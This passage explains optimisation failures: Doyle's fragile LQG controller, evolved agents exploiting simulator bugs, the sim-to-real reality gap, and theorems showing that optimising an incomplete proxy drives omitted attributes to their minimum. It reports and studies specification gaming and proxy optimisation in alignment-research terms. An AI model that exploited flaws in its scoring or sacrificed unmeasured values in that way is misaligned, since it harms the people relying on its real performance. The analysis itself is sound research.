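Control engineers often have a model that is very close to the real system, but in 1978 John Doyle showed that this may not be enough. He studied linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard method for keeping a system steady despite random disturbances and noisy sensors. The engineer writes down a linear model of the system and a penalty that adds up squared deviations and squared control effort. A formula then gives the controller with the lowest average penalty, without a search through candidates.

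The method became popular because it was automatic and gave a provably optimal controller. Bernhardsson and Åström note in *Control System Design* that engineers used it in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models were often available.

An LQG controller has two parts. An estimator uses a copy of the model to work out the system's state from the noisy measurements. A regulator then multiplies the estimated state by fixed numbers, called gains, to decide how hard to push.

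If sensors report the whole state directly, the controller needs no estimator, and the optimal regulator has a guaranteed safety margin. The system stays stable as long as the control action is more than half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit (Bernhardsson and Åström). Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, quoted in Tu (2017), reports that no margin is guaranteed once the controller has to estimate the state.

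Doyle proved this with an example. The state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which change at these rates:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + disturbance

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + m·u + disturbance

The controller chooses the push u, which an actuator of strength m delivers. The model assumes that m is exactly 1. Without control, any deviation from zero grows exponentially. The sensor measures only x₁, with some noise.

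The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q asks for tighter control. Let s be the strength of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise. The optimal regulator then has gain g and the optimal estimator has gain k, where

g = 2 + √(4 + q) and k = 2 + √(4 + s)

The controlled system is unstable whenever

(m − 1) · g · k > 1

An actuator that is too strong by more than 1/(gk) therefore makes the system unstable. Large values of q and s can make this tolerance arbitrarily small.

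| q and s | Gains g and k | Extra actuator strength that causes instability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.01% |

If the sensors reported both x₁ and x₂ exactly, the same regulator would be stable for every m above 2/g. With q = 1, it would be stable with any actuator that has more than 47 percent of the assumed strength, however strong.

The difference arises because the estimator predicts the effect of each push using its own copy of the model, which assumes that m is 1. If the real actuator is slightly stronger, the state moves further than predicted, and the estimator attributes the extra movement to a disturbance. The regulator responds to this false disturbance with another push, which is again too strong. Roughly speaking, the two gains amplify the original discrepancy, and if it grows faster than the controller can correct it, the system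 becomes unstable.

The calculation treats m as known, so it doesn't reward a controller for tolerating a wrong value of m. Asking for tighter control or preparing for larger disturbances raises the controller's gains and reduces that tolerance. Even when the objective is exactly what the designer wants, a model error of a hundredth of a percent can make the system unstable, and the loss then grows without limit.

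Doyle's example shows that optimality alone guarantees no margin, so engineers have to check the margin of each LQG design. It doesn't show that LQG controllers are usually fragile, and many have worked well.

### What the cases can show

Doyle's result is a proof, and Drela's is a set of calculations that anyone with a similar airflow program can repeat. The stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection are weaker evidence because they were selected for being surprising, so they cannot show how often such failures occur.

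The selection of cases probably also leaves out subtle exploits, because researchers noticed these ones when the results looked absurd. An error that made a creature swim 10 percent faster might have passed for good design. Published experiments supply few of the missing cases because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers usually report the final successful version and leave out the faults they fixed along the way. The editors suggest surveying practitioners.

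Some evidence suggests that the problem was not limited to Sims's software. Several groups later repeated his work on ordinary computers, some using ready-made physics engines, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* warns of deficiencies in those engines and pitfalls in using them.

Lehman and colleagues consider exploits useful as well as annoying, and call them "unintended debugging". A search can find faults that years of human use have missed. Researchers at the University of Freiburg applied an evolutionary algorithm to Q\*bert, an arcade game from the 1980s. The algorithm found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the next one. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising, which raised the record for such programs from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version,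 did not know about the bug.

Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, examined where 400 evolved braking programs failed. Some failures clustered near the aircraft masses and speeds for which the official requirements gave a maximum hook force. Feldt suggested asking the client whether the limit was really meant to apply only at those points. None of the programs overloaded the cable, so a weaker and cheaper one might have been enough. Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, built a tool that searches for unusual tests. In a case study, it exposed faults in both a program and its specification.

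Optimisation is a limited way to debug a simulator, however, because it mainly reveals errors that raise scores. If a simulator wrongly makes a good design fail, the search moves on to other designs, and the researcher sees nothing odd. Lehman and colleagues describe an error that nearly went unnoticed in this way. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in the air. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution still found controllers that reached the target, by turning the elbow slowly away from it and then whipping the elbow back so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The researchers looked for a fault only because the search had taken five times as long as before.

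## How faithful must a simulator be?

A simulator must be accurate about whatever the chosen candidate relies on, but it can be badly wrong about everything else. In one of the experiments below, a robot found its way through a real maze after its controller had evolved in a simulator that contained only straight corridors. But a designer rarely knows in advance what the candidate will rely on, because that depends on the optimiser, which favours candidates that the simulator overrates.

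A simulator's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the parts of the world that affect the result. The reality gap is the difference between a candidate's behavior in the simulator and its behavior in the world.

### Training in many simulated worlds

Designers rarely know the exact mass, friction or motor delay of a real robot, so many use domain randomisation. They train the policy in many versions of the simulator, drawing these values at random from a plausible range. A policy that works across the whole range is less likely to depend on one wrong value.

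The trained policy will still tend to look better in the simulator than it is. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. Write ξ for the settings of one simulated world, and J(θ, ξ) for the total reward that a policy with parameters θ can expect there. The designer wants the policy with the highest average over the whole range, J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]. Training can only use a sample of n worlds, so it maximises

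Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

The bias is the expected score of the winner minus the true score of the best policy, and it is never negative:

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

This is the optimizer's curse again, with the luck of the sample as the source of error.

A larger sample of worlds helps. Muratore and colleagues prove that adding a world never raises the winner's expected score. A policy's average score over n + 1 worlds equals the mean of the n + 1 averages found by leaving out one world at a time. The best policy for each smaller set does at least as well on that set as a single policy chosen for all n + 1 worlds.

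In an invented example, the floor is grippy in half of possible worlds and slippery in the other half. A careful gait scores 6 on either floor. A fast gait scores 10 on a grippy floor and 0 on a slippery one, so its true average is 5. The designer picks the gait with the higher average in a sample of these worlds, or the careful one if they tie.

| Worlds in the sample | Winner's average score in the sample | Chance of picking the fast gait | Winner's average true score |
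|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 25% | 5.75 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 17% | 5.8 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 2% | 6.0 |

Computing the bias exactly for a real robot would take infinitely many simulated worlds, so Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. They train a candidate on one set of worlds, then draw several fresh sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. They run both policies in the worlds the reference policy trained on, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. Because only the reference policy has trained in those worlds, its average lead tends to overstate the candidate's true shortfall. If training always found the best policy for each set, the expected overstatement would equal the simulation optimisation bias.

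The researchers calculate a cautious upper estimate of the lead. If it exceeds a limit set by the designer, they restart training with more worlds. Training can miss the best policy, so a reference policy sometimes loses in its own worlds. When that happens, they substitute a better reference policy, or count the lead as zero if they have none.

The method was tested on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. For comparison, a policy trained using only the manufacturer's values for each machine solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines it failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Policies trained with randomisation succeeded in most cases. These included policies from an earlier method that randomises the simulator without estimating the bias, so the randomisation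 probably contributed more to the success than the new stopping rule.

A larger sample removes only the bias that comes from sampling. The estimate assumes that the real machine lies within the randomised range, which nobody can guarantee. If every simulated world shares the same error, a policy can exploit it in all of them, and it will score just as well in a fresh sample. All the policies had a larger reality gap on the cart than on the plate. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the cause was the cart's worn plastic gear, which was not in any of the simulated worlds.

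### How much noise to add

An older precaution is to add random noise to the simulated sensors and motors, so that a controller cannot depend on small details of the simulation. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), tested how much noise is best. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulator from careful measurements of how the robot moved and sensed, and evolved neural networks to steer the robot around obstacles or towards a lamp.

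The researchers ran the simulator with no noise, with as much noise as they had measured on the robot, or with twice as much. For each task and noise level they ran evolution five times, then loaded the resulting networks onto the real robot. They marked each network themselves, out of 10, for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and for how closely the real behaviour matched it.

| Task | Simulated noise | Quality in simulation | Match with reality |
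|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured level did best throughout. The sizes of the differences are uncertain because each row covers five runs and the experimenters gave the marks, but individual networks show why the other two levels caused trouble.

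In the noiseless simulator, one network circled the room indefinitely by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned by the same angle twice, so it drifted off this path and hit obstacles on the side where the network did not use the sensors.

Too much noise can be just as misleading. One network evolved with double noise used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were only just lit, and their signals were too weak to drive it forward. In the simulator, the extra noise regularly made both signals strong enough at the same time. The real robot lacked the extra noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp. The match between simulated and real behavior scored 2 out of 10.

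The noise was meant to hide the simulator's errors, but because it was present in every trial, evolution could use it like any other feature of the simulated world.

### A maze simulator without a maze

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, drew a different lesson from that failure. He proposed minimal simulations, which model only the few interactions that the task needs and make everything else unreliable. The designer follows three steps:

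1. Choose the interactions between robot and world that are sufficient for the task, and model them.
2. Find every other feature that a controller could use, and change it so much from one trial to the next that no controller can depend on it.
3. Vary the modelled interactions slightly from trial to trial as well, so that a controller has to tolerate errors in the model.

The features must change between trials because a controller can learn to use a constant level of noise, as the light-seeking robot did. It cannot learn to use something that is present in one trial and missing in the next, since the score is an average over several trials and evolution favours controllers that succeed in all of them.

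Jakobi tested the idea on a task that required memory. A Khepera robot drove down the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn towards the same side at the junction. Its infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so they can't distinguish most of such a maze from a straight corridor. Jakobi therefore simulated the maze as two straight corridors. When the simulated robot had gone far enough along the first, the program turned it by ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of the second.

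The simulator had one obvious error, which was a wall behind the robot at the junction, where a real junction has an opening. Jakobi made the readings from that wall useless by setting them to the maximum in some trials, to low values in others and to random values in the rest. He also varied the width and length of the corridors, made the wheels pull slightly to one side, and changed the range of the sensors. The simulated robot had no momentum, and the whole simulator took about 300 lines of code and two small tables.

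Evolution took about four hours on a 1990s workstation, and the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then ran one evolved controller 60 times in real mazes with corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide. It turned the right way every time, even in the 11-centimetre corridors, which were narrower than the 13 to 23 centimetres used in the simulator.

His other test used a robot with a camera, suspended from a gantry. The robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square while lamps flickering at different frequencies made the scene's brightness unpredictable. Instead of modeling the lamps, the simulator gave the white shapes a brightness of 14 or 15 on a scale from 0 to 15, the black walls any value from 0 to 13, and the floor and ceiling any value on the scale. The real camera's mirror was warped and slightly misaligned, so Jakobi also shifted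 the simulated image and the corners of the shapes at random. The evolved controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials, and one of the five failures happened while Jakobi was blocking the light.

These results show that a crude simulator can be faithful enough if the designer knows what the task requires. That condition is hard to meet, because a designer who misses an unreliable feature leaves it open to exploitation, and one who randomises too much may find that no controller succeeds even in simulation. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to randomise or how, and argue that for walking robots in particular it is hard to know where to add noise. Jakobi reported success with an eight-legged robot, but each new robot and task needs its own analysis.

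### Trials on the real machine

A designer could avoid the problem by scoring every candidate on the real machine, but this is slow. Jakobi cites an experiment in which a Khepera robot took 65 hours to evolve the ability to drive without collisions, at 39 minutes per generation. Batteries also run down, parts break, and someone has to return the robot to its starting place.

Real trials also cover only the conditions in which they take place. Before Jakobi built his simulator for the gantry robot, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff evolved controllers for the same task on the robot itself, in about 36 hours. According to Jakobi, these controllers were about 80 percent reliable in certain lighting. They failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds during the day or changed the overhead lights, and they failed completely under the flickering lamps.

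The gantry controllers had evolved with real physics, a real camera and real motors. But the designers wanted the robot to work in more than the laboratory's usual lighting, and the score did not penalise controllers that depended on that lighting. The inequality for simulation optimisation bias also applies here if each ξ stands for the conditions on one real day instead of the settings of one simulated world.

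The comparison with Jakobi's controller does not isolate the effect of using simulation instead of reality, because he also used a different kind of neural network. He first tried the kind that the earlier team had used, but it never became reliable in his simulator. The better network may explain part of the improvement.

In real trials, evolution can use physical effects that the designer never thought of. Jakobi gives Adrian Thompson's evolved electronic circuits as an example. A minimal simulation lacks this advantage because it contains only the effects that the designer chose to model. But the same freedom made the gantry controllers fragile, because evolution can also use an effect that happens to be present during the trials and is missing later.

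### Learning where the simulator fails

Mouret and colleagues combined many simulated trials with a few real ones. Their four-legged robot had eight motors, and two numbers determined its gait. Its score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits evolved in simulation averaged 1,294 millimetres in the simulator and 411 millimetres on the real robot, where the results varied widely.

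With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map the scores of all possible gaits. They ran 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot, and estimated the scores in between. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the robot's map appeared to have only one. Many gaits that scored well in the simulator scored poorly on the robot, mainly because the simulator handled slipping feet and unstable gaits badly. But one simulated peak partly overlapped the real one, and gaits in the overlap covered more than 900 millimetres both in the simulator and on the robot.

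The simulator was thus good enough to find a useful gait, provided that the search stayed among gaits it simulated accurately. Mouret and colleagues' transferability approach is meant to learn which gaits those are. It scores each candidate on how far it travels in the simulator and on how closely its real path is predicted to match its simulated path.

The prediction comes from a handful of real trials. After each one, the researchers record the mismatch between the simulated and real paths. For an untested gait, the program takes a weighted average of the recorded mismatches, giving most weight to gaits that behaved similarly in simulation. It judges similarity by the distance the robot covered, the average height of its body and its final heading. Every 20 generations, the robot tries the gait that differs most from the others, which improves later predictions. At the end, the researchers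 choose the gait with the best simulated distance among those whose predicted match is good enough.

Over 200 generations this takes about ten real trials. The chosen gaits covered similar distances in the simulator and on the robot. In reality they went significantly further than gaits from any of the alternatives, including evolving directly on the robot with 20 trials, and evolving in simulation and then adjusting the gait on the robot. The method found a good gait that the simulator predicted correctly, but missed the best possible one, which would have covered about 1,500 millimetres.

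Mouret and colleagues also tried using the real trials to predict distance directly, which worked less well. They argue that predicting the mismatch between simulation and reality is easier. A program would have to learn the mechanics of a walking robot to predict distance without a simulator, whereas a simple rule, such as distrusting the simulator on every gait above a certain frequency, may be enough to predict where the simulator will fail.

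Ten trials were enough for a problem with two parameters and many good solutions. A robot with hundreds of parameters has far more ways to exploit a simulator, and ten trials would cover a much smaller share of them. The approach also needs a simulator that is accurate for at least some good candidates, so it fails if every good gait depends on a kind of contact that the simulator gets wrong.

### Do flexible controllers overfit the simulator?

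Some researchers compare the reality gap to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. If the comparison holds, a controller that can produce many different behaviours should have a larger reality gap than one restricted to a few.

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence. It compared nine methods of evolving neural networks to control a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots on five missions, such as gathering on a black patch or carrying imaginary food to a nest. Each method designed ten controllers per mission, with up to 200,000 simulation runs for each controller. All the methods used simulated noise and varied starting positions in training.

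The researchers added two methods for comparison. One, Chocolate, builds a controller from six ready-made behaviours, such as stopping or moving towards light, and six conditions for switching between them. It can produce far fewer behaviours than a neural network. The other was a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns by a random amount.

In simulation, the neural networks clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate and only slightly better than the random walk. The differences between the nine methods also disappeared, so the simulator did not help in choosing among them.

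The simulator was not especially crude, since the random walk scored about the same in simulation and in reality, and Chocolate's score dropped much less than the neural networks' scores did. Hasselmann and colleagues think friction was one cause of the drop, because simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls, whereas real ones got stuck. Small differences between individual robots also broke up the orderly circling that some networks depended on.

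Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's success to its smaller range of possible behaviours. The experiment only partly supports this. Some of the neural networks had a single layer with 50 weights, while others had an extra layer and about 350 weights. Both kinds did badly on the real robots, so using about a seventh as many weights was not enough to make the networks perform well.

Chocolate's advantage over the neural networks may come from having better options as well as fewer of them. People wrote its six behaviours, and presumably chose ones that work on real robots. Separating the two explanations would require restricting the neural networks to the same small range of behaviours, or giving Chocolate a large library of behaviours that exploit the simulator.

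### Tuning, randomising and adapting

Robotics has made considerable progress since these experiments. Policies trained largely in simulation now control four-legged robots on rough ground and have beaten human champions at drone racing. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, review how engineers achieve this. They distinguish the difference between the two environments from the difference in a policy's score, which they call the performance gap:

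performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

They think a simulator cannot reproduce the real environment exactly and does not need to. What matters is the performance gap, and a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors can have a small one. A small gap is not enough by itself, though. The random walk in the swarm experiment had almost no gap but was useless for the missions. Mouret and colleagues' two scores avoid this problem by rewarding both distance and predictability.

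Engineers usually begin by tuning the simulator. They run the real robot, record what it does, and adjust the simulated masses, friction and delays until the simulator reproduces the recording. But different combinations of values can reproduce the same recording, and more data of the same kind cannot show which is right. When a robot pushes a block across a table, the resistance could come from a heavy block, a rough table or both. A simulator with the wrong mass and a compensating error in the friction would predict every push correctly, then fail when the robot lifted the block. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that retain all the values that fit the recording, which can then serve as the range for domain randomisation.

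Some errors lie in the simulator's equations, so adjusting parameter values won't correct them. Engineers can instead train a neural network to predict the difference between simulated and real motion, and add its output to the simulator's prediction. One team used this method to correct the simulated aerodynamic forces on a fast-flying drone.

Tuning never removes the whole gap, so engineers also train policies to cope with what remains. Some programs automatically widen the randomised range as the policy improves. Others train an opponent to push the robot off balance, or train a policy to estimate how heavy or slippery things are from its recent movements and adjust. Engineers often subtract reward for large or abrupt actions, which makes the policy less likely to depend on fast movements that the simulator models badly.

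How much detail a simulator needs depends on how hard the policy drives the robot. For example, few simulators model the battery, whose voltage falls under heavy load, reducing the motors' torque. A robot that moves slowly may never be affected, but one that accelerates as hard as it can will have less power than in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues suggest limiting a new robot to slow movements at first, so that the simulator doesn't need to be as faithful.

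They also cite evidence that a more accurate model is not always better for control. Researchers got better results with a learned model that was most accurate near high-scoring behaviour than with one that was equally accurate everywhere. In another study, choosing the physical values that gave the best control worked better than using the most likely values.

A newer alternative is the world model, a neural network trained on recordings of the real world to predict what will happen next. This may give it a smaller reality gap than equations written by hand. But each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors can build up. If every step enlarged an existing error by 10 percent, 50 steps would make it more than 100 times as large. World models also tend to do poorly in situations unlike their recordings, and a search for high scores can lead a policy into such situations.

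### How well do simulated scores predict real ones?

A designer can check a simulator by testing several policies both in simulation and in reality and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in exact proportion to the simulated ones. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a low correlation is a problem even if the policies trained in the simulator do well. A change that raises scores in simulation may then make the real robot perform worse, so engineers have to test every change on the robot.

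The result depends on which policies the designer tests. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 swarm controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 45 missions. Automatic methods using the same simulator had produced most of the controllers, and human designers had produced the rest. All of the controllers had scores from real robots.

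The simulated score was typically within about 30 percent of the real one for controllers made by people or built from ready-made behaviours, as in Chocolate. For evolved neural networks, it was typically about six times the real score. The researchers also used the simulator to predict which controller in each of 43,520 pairs would do better on real robots. The predictions were right 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Many of the pairs were hard to separate because both controllers came from the same family of methods, but accuracy was only 51 percent even for pairs from different families.

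Ligot and Birattari then scored the same controllers in a second simulator, which nobody had used to design them. Its scores correctly identified the better controller in 54 percent of all pairs and in 67 percent of pairs from different families. This could be because the second simulator was more faithful. To test this, they used each simulator to design new controllers for two missions, with Chocolate and with EvoStick, the simplest of the nine neural-network methods.

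| Design method | Simulator used for design | Average loss of score on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Original | 29% |
| Chocolate | Second | 25% |
| EvoStick | Original | 81% |
| EvoStick | Second | 86% |

Switching simulators made no clear difference to either method. The second simulator had given better predictions because the controllers had not been optimised in it. Once controllers were evolved in it, its scores became just as inflated as the first simulator's.

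A second simulator is therefore useful as a test as long as the optimiser never trains on it, though the improvement was modest. Choosing between two controllers by the original simulator's scores lost, on average, 26 percent of the better one's real performance, and using the second simulator reduced this loss to 22 percent. The median score over 30 randomly varied simulators worked about as well as the second simulator, and using 500 was no better than using 30.

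No single level of fidelity is enough for every search. The same simulator gave reasonable predictions for hand-written swarm controllers but was wrong by a factor of six for neural networks evolved in it. To find out whether a simulator is good enough, a designer has to run real trials of the candidates the search selects, under the range of conditions they will meet in use. The designer has to repeat those trials whenever the search becomes more powerful or can choose from more behaviours.

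## What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

An optimiser sacrifices anything its objective leaves out if doing so raises the score even slightly, and this is true even in a perfect simulator. Under certain conditions, mathematicians can prove that a search pushed far enough leaves the designer worse off than before it began. The proofs don't show how soon the harm starts. In experiments, some incomplete objectives became harmful only when researchers trained larger models on them, and others did no harm.

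### A lens 23 metres long

In 1990 the organisers of a lens design conference asked participants to arrange four lenses, all made of the same glass, into a system with a focal length of 100 millimetres that formed the sharpest possible image. The score was the average blur of a point of light at three angles. Each lens had to be at least 2 millimetres thick, but the rules set no upper limit on size. The 11 best entries belonged to two families of designs, and the organisers concluded that these were probably the best possible.

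Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, used an evolutionary algorithm on a lens design problem. Its best design had a blur of 0.00167 millimetres, 23 percent less than the best human entry's 0.00218 millimetres. The design obeyed every rule, but it was 23 metres long and had one lens more than 20 metres thick, so nobody could have used it in a camera.

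An earlier search by members of the same group, described in *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002), limited each lens to a thickness of 250 millimetres. Its best design was about 60 centimetres long and had a blur of 0.0016 millimetres. By the group's measurements, the extra 22 metres in the later design did not make the image sharper. Length did not affect the score, so the later search did not favour short designs over long ones.

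A size limit constrains only size. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) describes a second lens, which a client needed for a real imaging system. This time the specification limited the length to 44 millimetres. Experts spent about 40 hours on their design, and the evolved one was almost twice as sharp as designed. The researchers then simulated 20 copies of each design with small manufacturing errors, such as a lens slightly too thick or off centre.

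| Effect of manufacturing errors on the blur | Experts' lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Increase from the most harmful single error | 109% | 1,500% |
| Average increase over 20 copies | 300% | 850% |
| Estimated blur that 90% of copies would stay below | 32 micrometres | 63 micrometres |

The evolved lens lost its advantage because the score didn't measure how hard the lens would be to make. Optical designers know from experience to reject shapes that are hard to make. Thibault and colleagues say that a good lens shape is hard to put into numbers, but they think a search could include sensitivity to manufacturing errors as a second objective.

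### Attributes that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of this problem. A state of the world consists of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the designer wants more of each. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as a constraint

C(s) ≤ 0

where C increases with every attribute. Attribute i also has a minimum, bᵢ. The proxy increases with each attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L of them. The optimiser can take any path through the states that resources allow, as long as the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

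Their first theorem is that if this process settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose one were still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, and spending those resources on a mentioned attribute would raise the proxy. A better-scoring state would therefore exist, so the process would not have settled.

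One of their examples is a content recommendation service with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy adds up only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

For example, suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none can fall below 0. Suppose also that the two attributes in each pair always change together.

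| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Designer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early trades raise both the proxy and the designer's utility. The last trade raises the proxy by only 0.14 and removes 2 points of diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in their calculations, and utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

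They explain the fall using an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). When revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, a little more of the resource would add seven times as much utility if spent on diversity rather than revenue, but the optimiser moves resources from diversity to revenue.

The first theorem does not show that the designer ends up worse off, because the lost attributes may matter too little. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either uses up the resources or brings utility below u. If that condition holds, and some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, optimising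 the proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below, however low u is.

The proof uses another swap. Compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. Reducing an unmentioned attribute of that state a little further, and spending the resources on a mentioned one, produces a state with a higher score, which must therefore be worth less than u. The same is true of every state the optimiser reaches with a score above that maximum.

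### How far can the missing attribute fall?

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, tests these conditions on an example with two attributes. Call them x, for happiness, and y, for beauty. Utility is x + y, neither can be negative, and the resource constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Beauty (y) is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Utility is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. A full search for the highest x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which gives a utility of 4.25.

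Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. A designer who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, loses 1.75, while one who starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, gains 0.25. The second designer could have gained more by stopping at x = 4. Some of the resources are unused at (2, 2), so x can rise to 4 before y has to fall, which brings utility to 6. Pushing x from 4 to 4.25 then loses most of that gain.

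Neth uses the example to argue that compactness is too weak a condition in one way. The example meets it, yet the designer who starts at (2, 2) still gains utility, because beauty (y) can't fall below 0. If it could fall to −10, the search would raise x by only another 0.07, to 4.32, and utility would drop to about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum is low enough, and in a real case it may not be.

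He also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. Suppose we rescale utility to

1 / (1 + e^(−(x + y)))

which always lies between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its place in the ranking, so the proxy still leads to the same poor result. But compactness now fails. Every state is worth more than 0, so the states worth at least 0 include all those that satisfy the resource constraint, and x and y can fall for ever without violating it. An objective can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

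Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest possible utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at the start, some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Combined with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that optimising the proxy does not reach the best state. Actual Balance implies that optimising the proxy ends in a state worth less than the starting one. In the example, the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2).

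Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that measures research success by counting publications. Publishing more papers of slightly lower significance might be an improvement. But if papers with no significance would leave the department worse off than it is now, however many it published, maximising the count must eventually do harm.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion it is used to prove. The first theorem shows that the missing attributes end at their minimum, and Actual Balance is the assumption that any such state is worse than the present. Still, it turns an abstract condition into a question that a designer can sometimes answer. A designer may not know how to weigh safety against speed but may be sure that no amount of speed would make up for having no safety. Actual Balance also requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a number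 for each one.

The size of the loss also matters, because measuring everything takes resources. In the example, a full search on the proxy ends 2.4 below the best possible state. If the resources needed to find out how much beauty matters and to measure it are worth less than that, the designer should use them. If they are worth more, the proxy may be the better choice, at least for the designer who starts at (2, 2).

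### What remains unproved about the short run

These theorems describe where a search ends, not how quickly or by what route it gets there. Starting from (2, 2), an optimiser might first use the spare resources and raise utility to 6, or it might discard all the beauty at once while raising x to 2.01, which would cut utility almost in half. The proxy rises in both cases, and both paths can end at (4.25, 0).

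Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an unmentioned attribute can fall without limit, an optimiser can destroy an arbitrarily large amount of it for a tiny gain in the proxy. In that case, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the optimiser off immediately. They prove a short-run gain only under the assumptions that the optimiser wastes nothing, the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the state stays close to the start.

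Neth acknowledges that describing failure in the short run would take further assumptions about the path. His model also leaves out uncertainty, other agents and events outside the optimiser's control, any of which might keep the optimiser from driving the missing attributes to their minimum. The swap argument assumes that the optimiser can get more of one thing by giving up some of another, so it does not apply if reducing the missing attribute gains nothing or if the optimiser cannot reduce it.

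### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

If leaving things out is dangerous, a designer might try to put enough in. Marklund and colleagues, whose work on catastrophic outcomes came up earlier, calculate how much information this would take. Their March 2026 result is that a highly capable agent with a fixed proxy can produce acceptable outcomes on average only if

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ ε)

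Here I is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the designer's preferences. V† is the lowest acceptable performance on a scale where 1 is the best possible. The number ε is close to 0 when an agent that optimised an unrelated objective would achieve almost nothing of value. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. The number p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances.

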